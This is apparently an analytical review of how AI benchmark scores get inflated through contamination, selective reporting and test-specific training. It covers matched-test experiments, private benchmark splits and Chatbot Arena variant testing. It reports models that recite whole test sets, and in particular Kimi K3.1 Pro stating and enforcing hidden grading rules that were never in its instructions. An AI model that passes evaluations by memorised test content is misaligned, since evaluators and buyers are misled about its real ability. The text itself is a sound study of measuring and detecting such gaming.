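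Suppose instead that she will toss a coin after the work is finished and pay for only one task. A worker who puts 10 hours into his easier task gets paid for either 10 hours or none. If he puts 5 hours into each, he gets paid for 5 hours either way. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will tend to split his time. But the coin toss still exposes him to more risk than an open contract that gets the same total effort, and the employer has to compensate him for the extra risk.

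Secret weights are therefore worth using only under certain conditions. An open contract is always better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker is too tolerant of risk to do both tasks, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Secrecy works best when the worker only weakly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and when the employer measures his performance with little noise. So an evaluator who hides her weights may have good reason to make her test more precise.

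Some of these conditions fit AI benchmarks better than others. Developers probably know better than evaluators which abilities they can improve easily. But balance matters less to a buyer who can use one company's model for programming and another's for medical questions. Ederer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the employer can't divide the job between two workers.

Developers may not dislike risk either, especially if most of the reward goes to whoever comes first. Suppose one developer specialises in programming, another in medicine, and a third divides its effort equally between them. If the evaluator secretly picks one subject, the specialist in that subject wins, and the balanced developer never comes first. Secret weights would then encourage developers to gamble on a speciality, which is the opposite of what Bentham wanted. This example isn't in the paper, which has only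 one worker, but it suggests that secret weights work better when developers have to reach a pass mark than when they compete for first place.

### Random decisions and noisy evidence

Someone who uses scores to make decisions can also discourage gaming by being less predictable. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a decision-maker who announces how she will decide on applicants. The applicants can then spend resources to change their scores without changing their real quality.

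In one of their examples, half of the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. Getting accepted is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the decision-maker accepts everyone with a score of 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores, so she accepts everybody and is right only half of the time. No other fixed rule does better. If she instead accepts every 2 and also accepts each 1 with a probability of 0.5, an unqualified applicant would gain only 0.5 by raising his score. That is no more than it costs, so he doesn't raise it. She is then right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, for an accuracy of 0.75.

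Randomness helps here because the scale stops at 2. In another example, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants with at least 50 are qualified, and gaining each extra point uses up a third of the benefit of acceptance. The decision-maker can instead raise the pass mark from 50 to 52. Reaching it is then not worthwhile for unqualified applicants, although qualified applicants with 50 or 51 have to gain one or two extra points. For AI, this suggests that randomness is most useful on saturated benchmarks, where there is no room for a higher pass mark.

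The decision-maker also has to keep her promise. Once the unqualified applicants have left their scores at 1, she can identify them and will want to reject them all. If they expect her to do that, they will raise their scores to 2 after all. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists for every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. As with underweighting a score, the promise is harder to keep when there are several decision-makers. A random rule may also be unacceptable for other reasons. For example, a regulator could hardly approve a randomly chosen half of the AI systems that fail a safety test.

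Noisier scores can have a similar effect without requiring a promise, because a decision-maker can't act on information she never receives. Braverman and Garg construct cases in which adding noise makes decisions more accurate, and others in which it also removes a disadvantage for a minority group whose costs of gaming differ from the majority's. Their model has a single round and no reputation to protect, yet it supports Ekmekci and colleagues' conclusion that precision can hurt. But the costs and noise in these cases are carefully chosen, and applicants have only one score, which they can't raise by becoming better qualified. Adding noise to a benchmark that rewards real improvement could easily do more harm than good.

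### A simulated market with private tests

All these models have one evaluator or decision-maker and leave out the rest of the market. Dave and colleagues' simulation, published in October 2026, includes six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. In the main runs, language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern users and the media. A second version uses fixed rules for everyone.

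Each simulated AI model has six abilities: reasoning, programming, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus noise, and each developer's published score is its best so far. Developers don't know the exact weights, so they estimate them from the scores they receive and invest accordingly. Users' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but with weights that reflect what they need. The study measures the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the users whose needs most resemble what that benchmark tests.

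A private benchmark differs from a public one in three ways. It puts different weights on the six abilities from those that developers can infer from public information, it publishes scores only every three months, and its noise depends on how many items the evaluator holds out. Dave and colleagues compared five conditions:

- all 13 benchmarks public
- eight public, three partly private and two private
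- all partly private, with weights closer to the public ones
- all private
- a control with private reporting but the same weights as the public benchmarks

When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on ten of the 13 and widened on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten main runs. In the version with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine. In the control condition, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. The consistent pattern must therefore come from the different weights, not the delay or the noise.

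The clinical benchmark shows how this happens. Its public version gives knowledge a weight of 0.65, but the full set of benchmarks gives reasoning more weight than knowledge, so developers invest more in reasoning and become better at it. The private version moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning. If the benchmark used only these two abilities, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, a model with a knowledge score of 50 and a reasoning score of 70 would score 57. With equal weights it would score 60, although it is no better at clinical work. If users' satisfaction were 55, the gap between the benchmark score and satisfaction would grow from 2 points to 5.

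Whether the gap narrows therefore depends on which abilities gain weight, whether the original score was too high or too low, and which other benchmarks are in the set. When Dave and colleagues added a test of specialist knowledge to the initial set, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in any of the runs with fixed rules. When they measured satisfaction only among users who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed category.

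In the runs with fixed rules, keeping tests private mostly changed how the evaluator scored the models and had little effect on what developers built, so the ten narrower gaps aren't evidence that private tests discourage gaming. Dave and colleagues took the models from the end of those runs and scored them with both sets of weights. The change in weights explained 93% to 96% of the movement in the gaps, and the models' abilities were almost the same whether the tests were public or private. The simulation also has no individual questions for a model to memorise. It uses the difference between public and private weights to represent contamination, benchmark-specific training and differences in test construction together, so it can't separate their effects.

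Dave and colleagues set the benchmarks' weights by hand, using real benchmarks as a guide, and chose the direction in which the private versions differ. The ten-to-three split is therefore not an estimate of how often private tests would help in reality. The agreement between the language-model runs and the fixed-rule runs doesn't change this, because both use the same weights. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and say that it doesn't predict any real market.

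A simulation like this can still refute the general claim that private tests always bring scores closer to users' experience, because one coherent counterexample shows that the claim needs another assumption. It also gives researchers a reason to check whether the private version of a benchmark gives more weight than the public version to abilities that developers have already worked hard to improve. They could do this by analysing how scores on the two versions correlate with scores on other tests. Until they do, an evaluator who replaces a public test with a private one can't assume that a change in scores comes from removing manipulation, because the new test may measure a different mix of abilities.

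## Experiments comparing public tests with unseen versions

The usual experiment gives the same models a public test and a matched test, which is a new test built to be equally hard. If a model scores 80 on the public test and 70 on the new one, its developer may have gained 10 points by preparing for the public questions, or the new questions may be harder. This ambiguity makes manipulation hard to measure directly.

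Let m be the number of points that preparation adds to the public score, h the number that the same preparation adds to the new score, and d the number of points by which the new test is harder. Then

public score − new score = d + (m − h) + noise.

Researchers want to measure m − h, the gain that comes from preparing for the public test's particular questions. If the new test is harder, the gap between the two scores is larger than m − h. Preparation that carries over to the new test doesn't show up in the gap, whether it taught the model something useful or only made it familiar with the format. Suppose practice on similar problems adds 20 points to the public score and 18 to the new one. If the tests are equally hard, the gap is only 2 points, even if the practice didn't improve the model's work outside the tests.

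### Telling a harder test from an inflated score

Researchers can estimate d by giving both tests to people, who have not trained on either. They can also use models trained before the public test was published, since any gap between those models' scores on the two tests must come from difficulty or chance. The cleanest method is to write all the questions together, divide them at random and publish only one half.

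Another approach is to compare models by the gap between their public and new test scores. If the new test's extra difficulty lowers every model's score by the same number of points, d cancels out, and a model with an unusually large gap probably gained more from preparation. But a harder test rarely lowers all scores equally. If it halves each model's odds of answering correctly, a model at 90% falls to 82%, while a model at 50% falls to 33%.

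Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows that scores can fall unevenly. Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin, deliberately made this version of its programming benchmark harder than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading standards are stricter.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
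| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2's score fell 26 points on the new version and Claude Opus 5.5's fell only 9, but the versions aren't matched, so these drops don't measure how much the old scores were inflated. The six models started within 8 points of one another, so their starting scores don't explain much of the difference between the drops. The new version's larger tasks and stricter grading could easily separate models that scored similarly on smaller tasks. Some of the old scores may have been inflated too, but the table doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

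### What the earlier experiments found

Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar ran the best-known early experiment in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers had spent most of a decade tuning image-recognition models to its public test images. Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and the gaps between them were slightly larger. This suggests that years of tuning had not mostly taught models the quirks of the old images, because the most recent gains would then have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones.

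Most of the fall in accuracy later turned out to come from the difficulty of the new images. Recht and colleagues had tried carefully to match the two sets by how often people agreed that a photograph showed the object on its label. They estimated this from a small number of people per photograph, so some of the images they chose for high agreement had scored high only by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), and the average fall shrank from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

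*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, describes GSM1k, the closest equivalent for language models. They wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic, and kept them private. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in the solutions, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

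Models tend to assign higher probability to text they saw in training. In the GSM1k study, models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text generally had larger gaps between their scores on the two tests, which suggests some memorisation. The correlation was only moderate, so memorisation doesn't account for all of the differences between models.

A model trained on thousands of similar arithmetic problems would do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so this experiment could have missed a large amount of benchmark-specific training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt looked for such training in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) by comparing more than 50 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. Models released after November 2023 scored higher than older ones built with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then trained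 all the models on the same practice material, the idea behind tune-before-test, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress must therefore have come from preparation that the older models had missed, and that preparation did not require leaked questions.

### Familiar programming tasks with small changes

An evaluator can also alter public tasks instead of writing new ones. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026) built MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the programming benchmark described at the start, and updating the reference solutions and automatic checks to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. A model should be able to adapt if it works from the instructions, but it will break the new rule if it reproduces a remembered solution.

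*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun with two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 75.8% of attempts on the original 89 tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, a fall of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Chance probably doesn't explain falls this large. With 89 tasks, the standard error of each fall is at most about 7 points, and it should be smaller because the two versions share most of their content and the models attempted each task more than once. But chance could easily explain the 2.5-point difference between the two falls. Kimi also stayed ahead, by 8.0 points on the original tasks and 5.5 on the altered ones. The rerun therefore gives no evidence that either developer unfairly ranked above the other.

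It's harder to rule out that the altered tasks are more difficult. An unusual requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, even if it has never seen the original task. A useful control would add the same kinds of requirement to tasks written after the models' training ended. If scores fell by 14 points there too, the models would simply be bad at following unusual instructions. That would still matter to a buyer, but it wouldn't be evidence that familiarity had inflated the original scores.

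### Models that know rules nobody gave them

An agent's reasoning can provide evidence of contamination without any comparison of difficulty. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to carry out by typing commands. After an agent finishes, a program runs checks that the agent could not see. If the agent's reasoning mentions a rule that appears only in those checks, the agent may have learned the rule in training.

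In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a report from R40 Research, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) looked for hidden test rules in attempts by Kimi K3.1 and its predecessor, Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 stated hidden rules as though they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the hidden rule.

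*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the experiment and found a smaller but similar difference. During ordinary work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63 (1.6%). If the two models were equally likely to do this on each task, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in sixty comparisons. When the researchers started each model's reasoning in a way that led it to list its instructions, the newer model included apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and the older one on 6.

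In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden check used. Harmony textbooks give fairly standard ranges for each voice, so this match is less conclusive than it looks. In another task, a calculation about radioactivity in food, the model's reasoning included a possible extra correction and a physical reason for making it. The model left the correction out because of a prohibition that it attributed to its instructions, although they contained none. Its answer fell inside the range that the hidden check accepted.

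An automatic judge counted the rules, and some are probably good guesses. Kimi K3's results show roughly how often guessing occurs, although a more capable model might guess better. The results from the edited task files are harder to explain as guessing, because a model inferring sensible rules from the task should have dropped a rule when the task contradicted it.

These counts don't measure how many points Kimi K3.1 Pro gained from remembering rules. It might have passed some of the nine tasks even if it hadn't known the rule, and it might have used other remembered rules without writing them down. The evidence for contamination is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of score inflation.

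Contamination affects models from more than one developer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which examined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports signs of training leakage on that benchmark. It also reports that some of the tests were faulty, which can increase the advantage a model gets from leaked content. If a test checks for a detail that the instructions never mention, a programmer who hasn't seen the test will often fail it, while a model that has seen it will pass. Ganhotra wants every coding leaderboard to disclose the hidden requirements that its tests assume. Putting those requirements into the instructions would remove the advantage of having memorised them, so in this case publishing more of the test could make scores more informative.

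### Base models that recite whole tests

Contamination can also enter at the first stage of training, when developers train a model on huge quantities of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers later turn it into an assistant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if it had not appeared in the input and the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer.

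Baidu's model, which had earlier reproduced four programming problems in order, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval in the full experiment. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and 34.6% of GPQA. The researchers then recalculated every model's average with the leaked items marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
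|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The leakage is hard to dispute, because a model is very unlikely to produce hundreds of test questions word for word by chance. The researchers identified one exception, the pronoun test WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model given one sentence can often work out the other, and all four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of that test. The low figures for DeepSeek and Tencent on other tests suggest that a developer can keep most public test items out of its training data, or at least prevent a model from memorising them.

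ERNIE falls from first place to last in the final column, but that column overstates the loss because it counts every memorised item as one the model would otherwise have failed. On HumanEval, the correction lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%, which is lower than one would expect from a modern model that had never seen the test.

The published figures make it possible to check this assumption by calculating ERNIE's score on the items it didn't recite. On GSM8K, it got about 92% of the recited items right and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, the figures are about 99% and 97%. If the unrecited items were clean and equally hard, ERNIE's true GSM8K score would be about 86, and memorisation would have added only about 5 points. Marking the recited items wrong instead lowers its score by 74 points, to 17.

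However, a model that can recite four-fifths of a test in order has probably trained on the unrecited items too, and may remember their answers without being able to reproduce the whole questions. In that case, 86 is inflated as well. The only way to find out is to give ERNIE new problems of the same kind, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k.

The correction can also be too lenient. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has more thorough checks and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced HumanEval's solutions, so the strict matching rule counted only 6.1% of HumanEval+ as leaked and left most of ERNIE's score unchanged. The final column therefore penalizes detected leaks severely, but it is a poor estimate of what the models would have scored without them.

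### Two benchmarks with a public and a private part

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) divided their benchmark at random, which avoids most problems of matching public and private tasks. Each of the 1,000 tasks requires an agent to find and combine the right software tools, such as search engines and databases. The researchers published 500 tasks, including the expected facts and a worked solution for each, and kept the other 500 private. They then tested 20 models from six developers or groups of developers on both halves.

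Nearly every model did better on the public half of the tasks, by up to 9.6 points. Only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half, by 0.8 points. OpenAI's models had an average gap of 8.4 points, compared with 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for models with openly available weights.

Bandi and colleagues call the gaps an "audit signal", a reason to investigate further, and decline to use them to rank developers by how much they trained on the public tasks. They point out that they have few models and uneven numbers from each developer. The gaps could also plausibly be due to chance. For a model that passes 65% of tasks, the standard error of the gap between two random halves is about 3 points. All the models took the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be easier, nearly all of them would do better on it, and the 19 positive gaps would be closer to one piece of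 evidence than to 19 independent ones.

The result for OpenAI's o3 Pro is a further reason for caution. OpenAI released the model in June 2025, and Bandi and colleagues designed part of MCP-Atlas in response to a benchmark that appeared that August, so o3 Pro almost certainly did not train on the tasks. Yet its gap must be at least 7.0 points, because OpenAI's gaps run from 7.0 to 9.6. Something other than exposure can therefore produce a gap of that size. The public half may suit OpenAI's models, or the software that connects models to the tools, which differs by developer, may matter more on some tasks than on others. If the same explanation applies equally to OpenAI's newer models, exposure can explain at most 2.6 points of their gaps.

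Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, found a gap in the opposite direction, with models scoring lower on the public questions. Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote 142 questions on the rules that doctors in Australia must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. He published 30 and held out 112. Together, the 28 models answered 68.3% of the public questions correctly and 72.0% of the held-out ones. Only seven models scored higher on the public questions.

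This result is weak evidence that nobody prepared for the public questions. With only 30 public questions, a difference in difficulty of about 6 points could easily arise by chance and hide a few points of inflation. Epstein's range of 1.5 to 6.3 points for the average difference accounts for variation in which models were tested, but not in which questions were used. Epstein also tested all the models between July and October 2026, when the benchmark was new, so most of them probably had no opportunity to train on it.

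Epstein says the comparison isn't a test of contamination. For that, he would need a canary string, a unique piece of text placed alongside the questions so that anyone can later check whether a model has learned it. Alternatively, he could publish a digital fingerprint of the held-out questions, which would prove that he hadn't changed them since.

The AusClinBench and o3 Pro results show that a public score can be about 4 points below or 7 points above a private one, even with little or no opportunity for contamination. A 5-point gap on a single benchmark is therefore not convincing evidence that a developer has manipulated its score. Evaluators could make such gaps more informative by testing the models before publishing anything and again after new models come out. The first gap would measure the difference in difficulty, and only a change from it would need another explanation.

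### When unequal gaps change the ranking

Two models swap places on the new test if the higher scorer's result drops more than the other's and the difference between the drops is larger than its lead on the public test. The effect on a ranking therefore depends on how close the models' public scores are and how much their developers prepare.

On MCP-Atlas, the average gap between public and private scores is 3.6 points larger for OpenAI models than for Anthropic models. GPT-5.4 passed 70.6% of all 1,000 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 70%. If each had its developer's average gap, GPT-5.4 would lead by a little over 2 points on the public half and trail by about 1 on the private half. A buyer who relied on the public half would then choose GPT-5.4 over Claude Opus 4.5, but would get only slightly worse performance on the private tasks. Changing the AI model that graded the answers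 could matter as much, since it moved individual scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points.

The four base models could be a more serious case. ERNIE originally leads the second-placed model by about 5 points, and marking its leaked items wrong lowers its score by almost 17. If the same share of the removed credit was undeserved for every model, ERNIE would lose first place with a share above about 35% and come last with one above about 48%. Comparing recited and unrecited items puts the share at only 6% on GSM8K and 2% on OpenBookQA, which would leave ERNIE comfortably first. The share could be much higher if ERNIE had memorised the unrecited items too. The figures show that contamination differed enormously between developers and could have changed the winner, but they don't show whether it actually changed the winner.

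Unequal preparation probably changes the order of models with similar scores, which are common at the top of AI leaderboards. There is much less evidence that it puts weak models far above strong ones. Models ranked in much the same order on a new version of ImageNet's test, despite years of public testing, and the leading models' scores fell little on GSM1k. But both experiments are several years old, and developers now have more to gain from a high score. Neither experiment could detect preparation that raised scores equally on the old and new tests.

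### Published questions and published scores

None of these experiments measures the effect of publishing scores. MCP-Atlas and AusClinBench keep some questions private, but their results are public, and developers want to do well on the private questions too. The public and private parts differ in whether developers can read the questions. A gap in scores between them can therefore be evidence about the effect of releasing test content, but the effect of putting a score on a public leaderboard, rather than showing it to a single buyer, remains unknown.

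An evaluator could study whether publishing scores encourages manipulation by using several new tests of similar quality and keeping all the questions secret. She would randomly choose some tests for a public leaderboard and send the results of the others only to a few buyers. A year later, she would give new models both groups of tests along with fresh matched versions. If public scores encouraged manipulation, the gap between scores on the original and fresh versions should grow faster for the leaderboard tests. She would also need to check whether each set of scores still predicted how useful the models were in practice, since inflation alone may not make scores less informative.

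Even this experiment would miss some of the effect, because a developer that prepares for a public programming test will also improve its score on a private one of the same kind, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to use tests of quite different abilities or compare developers that had reason to care about different leaderboards.

The experiments also show that publishing a test's content helps outsiders detect leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could identify HumanEval problems in ERNIE's output because anyone can read HumanEval. If a private test leaked, only its owner and others who had seen it could recognise its problems in a model's output, and the owner might not want to check.

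## Observed behaviour on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's ratings can be misleading even though it has no fixed questions to leak, and Singh and colleagues investigated why. They collected results from about 2 million head-to-head votes, called battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They started the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

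### Testing in private and publishing the best

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. Developers receive the results privately, can withdraw any version, and appear on the leaderboard only with the version they release. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified the models partly from their answers about who made them, which can be wrong.

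*The Leaderboard Illusion* does not report how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants on Chatbot Arena, because the researchers couldn't see the private ratings. To see what a developer could gain, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which were rated 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

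Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish either result will publish the higher one. With margins that wide, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points a little over a quarter of the time.

### How much the best of many results is inflated

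How large this effect can be depends on the number of votes. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles. If a model faces opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly 348/√n points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes. This is close to the uncertainty reported for the identical copies.

If a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest rating, that rating exceeds the true one by an average of 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. These figures are the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

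| Variants tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

A developer with 27 identical variants would therefore gain about 22 points without training any of them for the test. That is larger than the gap that contained four other models. But a 22-point lead means winning only 53% of battles, so a buyer misled by it would usually choose a model almost as good as the one she should have picked.

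Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced much larger gains, reported in their paper as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure looks about right for the effect of luck.

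Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best isn't only a matter of luck. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the noise after 1,000 votes. The highest-rated variant would then score about 31 points above the developer's average, and about half of that lead would reflect a real preference among Arena's visitors. Arena defends private testing by saying that it helps developers find their best models.

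The other half would shrink as new votes came in. If the leaderboard kept the original 1,000 votes and added 2,000 after release, the inflation would fall from about 16 points to 5. Arena is therefore right that the bias fades, but it is largest at launch, when the developer announces the model.

Readers can't correct for the bias because they don't know how many variants a developer tested. If a reader knew that a rating was the highest of 27 for identical models, she could subtract 22 points. If she could see all 27 ratings, she could average them and get an estimate with a standard error of about 2 points. Publishing more would make the leaderboard more informative in this case.

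The audit by Singh and colleagues can't establish how much of this behaviour publication causes, because it had no similar leaderboard with unpublished ratings for comparison. A public ranking makes a high result more valuable, but a developer that shows its results privately to one buyer can also leave out the bad ones.

### Unequal access to conversations

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena can record every request the model receives, so it collects more data if it has more variants on the site or if the site shows its models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles. Reka's highest figure was 3.3%.

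Old requests are useful to developers because visitors submit some of them again. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with a large sample of one month's requests therefore already has some of the requests that will be used to test models the next month.

To find out how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, using an AI judge to compare their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

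| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain mentioned earlier. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model's live rating would rise by a similar amount. MMLU is also an imperfect comparison, because the training could have made the model better at conversation without raising its score on academic questions. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise scores on Arena-style tests. Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the data this way, but they have no direct evidence of how much.

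Arena also said that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and lists models with downloadable weights separately. The two groups add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is about what counts as open.

Some errors in the rankings come from the operators rather than developers. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena can compare two models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents, but this method assumes that visitors' requests stay similar over time. In a simulation with four models, the researchers retired one model and then gradually changed the kind of request. This altered the final order of the models, including those that stayed.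 A developer's model could therefore fall in the rankings even if no rival gamed them.

### What the operators changed

The leaderboard's rules changed after a dispute about Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters, which differed from the public release. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and update their policies.

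Arena denied that private testing had been an unstated privilege, arguing that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear. LMArena added that statement to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier set of rules that also let developers receive up to 20% of the votes on their private models.

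Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow multiple private variants and send the results only to the developer. Arena has not adopted the ban on withholding results or the limit on variants, such as three at a time, that Singh and colleagues requested. It now publishes a list of retired models, as they recommended.

If Arena tested a model anonymously, it also marks the model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena originally promised to do this only for developers that tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and it set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. A developer that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4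 episode.

These rules reduce the effect of luck over time, but readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried. Arena could measure the remaining inflation by publishing each model's pre-release rating alongside a rating based only on later votes. If the pre-release rating were consistently higher for developers that tested many variants, the average difference would be a direct estimate of the inflation from selection.

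### Whether hidden questions keep a benchmark useful for longer

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation on 60 text benchmarks. One of their hypotheses was that benchmarks with public test data saturate faster than those with private data.

They measured saturation by comparing the scores of the best and fifth-best models:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

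The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues classed a benchmark's saturation as high or very high if its index was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met this threshold.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how they calculated the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 87%. Their method gives an index of 0.87, which counts as saturated. If all 1,000 items counted, the index would be about 0.01, and the test would separate the two models fairly well. When they checked the effect of using the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories,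 so the order is more trustworthy than the count.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis. But they had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. With 29 of the 60 saturated overall, there is about a 6% chance that none of the four private ones would be saturated even if hiding the questions had no effect. A simple comparison of saturation rates therefore couldn't have detected even a very large benefit at the usual 5% level. The study gives little reason to believe that hidden questions prevent saturation, but it can't show that they don't help.

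The study also does not test whether publishing scores does harm. Akhtar and colleagues needed leaderboard results to calculate the index, so all 60 benchmarks, including those with private questions, had published scores.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose with age, from 42.9% among those released in the previous two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more items.

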